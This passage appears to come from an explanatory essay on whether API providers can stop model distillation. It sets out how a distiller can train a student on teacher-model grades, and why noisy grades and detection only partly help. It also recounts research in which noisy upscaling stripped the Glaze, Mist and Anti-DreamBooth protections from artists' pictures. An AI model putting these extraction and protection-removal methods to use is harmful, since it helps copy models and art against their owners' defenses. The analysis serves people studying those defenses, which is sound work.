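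For open-ended tasks, the distiller can use the teacher as a grader, as Anthropic says one laboratory did with Claude. The student writes $m$ answers to a prompt, and the teacher gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$ with an average of $\bar r$. A simple form of reinforcement learning then moves the student's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log q(y_i)$$

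where $q(y_i)$ is the student's probability for its own answer $y_i$. If three answers score 9, 5 and 4, the average is 6 and the differences are +3, −1 and −2. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The student never sees any of the teacher's writing, so antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and summaries have nothing to act on.

A whole-number score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, far less information than a 2,000-token answer, which gives 2,000 labels. But the score evaluates the student's own attempt, including mistakes the teacher would never make. Grading is also cheap, because most of the tokens are input. At the price of Claude Opus 5, reading a 2,000-token answer plus 500 tokens of question and rubric costs 1.25 cents. Grading eight attempts at each of 100,000 prompts would cost about $10,000, or about $30,000 if the model writes 1,000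 tokens of reasoning before each score.

Random errors in the grades are a weak defense. Suppose the grade is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the provider flips it with probability $\rho$. If the true grade is $r$, the expected grade is

$$(1-\rho)\,r+\rho\,(1-r)=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,r$$

The first $\rho$ is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the distiller subtracts the average, leaving the true signal scaled by $1-2\rho$. If 10% of the grades are wrong, the training signal is still 80% as strong and points in the right direction on average, but a customer who uses the grades directly gets one wrong result in ten. A consistent bias would mislead the student more, but it would mislead customers in the same way.

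The distiller can also train a copy of the grader, as Sun and colleagues did, and stop paying for scores. A provider could refuse grading requests or look for accounts that repeatedly send the same rubric, but many honest customers also use models to grade other models' answers.

Studies of distillation defenses have mostly trained students on text, so they provide little evidence of how much a student gains from grades alone. A student may learn to get high grades without getting better at the task, and grades can't reward a strategy the student never tries. A distiller would probably begin with some text from the teacher and use grades later.

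### What happened to protected art

Artists have faced a similar problem, since anyone can train an image generator to imitate an artist's style from a few pictures. Artists can use tools such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to make small changes to their pictures before publishing them. Glaze and Mist change a picture so that the generator's internal representation of it resembles a different style. Anti-DreamBooth makes the picture harder for the generator to reconstruct during training. People have downloaded such tools more than a million times.

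In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested all three protections on work by ten artists. For each artist, they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. People then compared these images with images from a model trained on the unprotected originals. They would prefer the images made from protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

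The most effective attack, *noisy upscaling*, adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through a public tool for enlarging images, which removes the noise and most of the protection. People preferred the resulting images more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the pictures. The attack worked about equally well for famous painters and for living artists whose work hardly appeared in the generator's training data.

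Glaze's developers had tested a similar attack that compresses the picture before enlarging it, and reported that Glaze resisted it. Enlarging makes compression marks worse, but the enlarging tool had learned to remove random noise, so the attack succeeded when the researchers added noise instead of compressing the picture. Glaze also lost much of its effect when the researchers used a different training script, even with no attempt to remove the protection. People then preferred 30% of the images made from protected art, compared with at most 10% in the developers' own evaluation.

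The developers released new versions of Glaze and Mist after the study, and the same attacks worked on them too. Glaze 2.1 then added defenses against these specific attacks, but it can't protect pictures already published. Artists have to choose a protection first, after which imitators can wait for a better way to remove it. Hönig and colleagues conclude that this puts artists at a permanent disadvantage.

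### Does the comparison hold for an API?

A provider is in a better position than an artist because it can change the defense for every new answer. If a cleanup script starts to work, the provider can switch to another method the next day, use different methods for different accounts, or stop serving an account. Imitating an artist takes only about 18 pictures, while distilling a model usually takes thousands of answers or more, which gives the provider time to notice.

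Once a distiller has collected answers, the provider faces the same problem as the artist. The distiller can store the answers, clean them in several ways, test each version on small students, and use the method that works best. If a better method appears a year later, the distiller can apply it to the same data. The provider also has less room than the artist to hide changes. A tool can slightly alter every pixel of a picture without anyone noticing, but text consists of separate words, and even one wrong word can confuse a reader or spoil a calculation.

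On the other hand, a model's old answers lose value as new models appear, while an artist's style may be worth imitating for decades, so an API defense can be useful even if it holds for only a few months. When presenting the work of Savani and colleagues, Zico Kolter similarly saw value in closed models staying ahead of open ones for at least some time, so that people can learn what new models can do before anyone can easily copy them.
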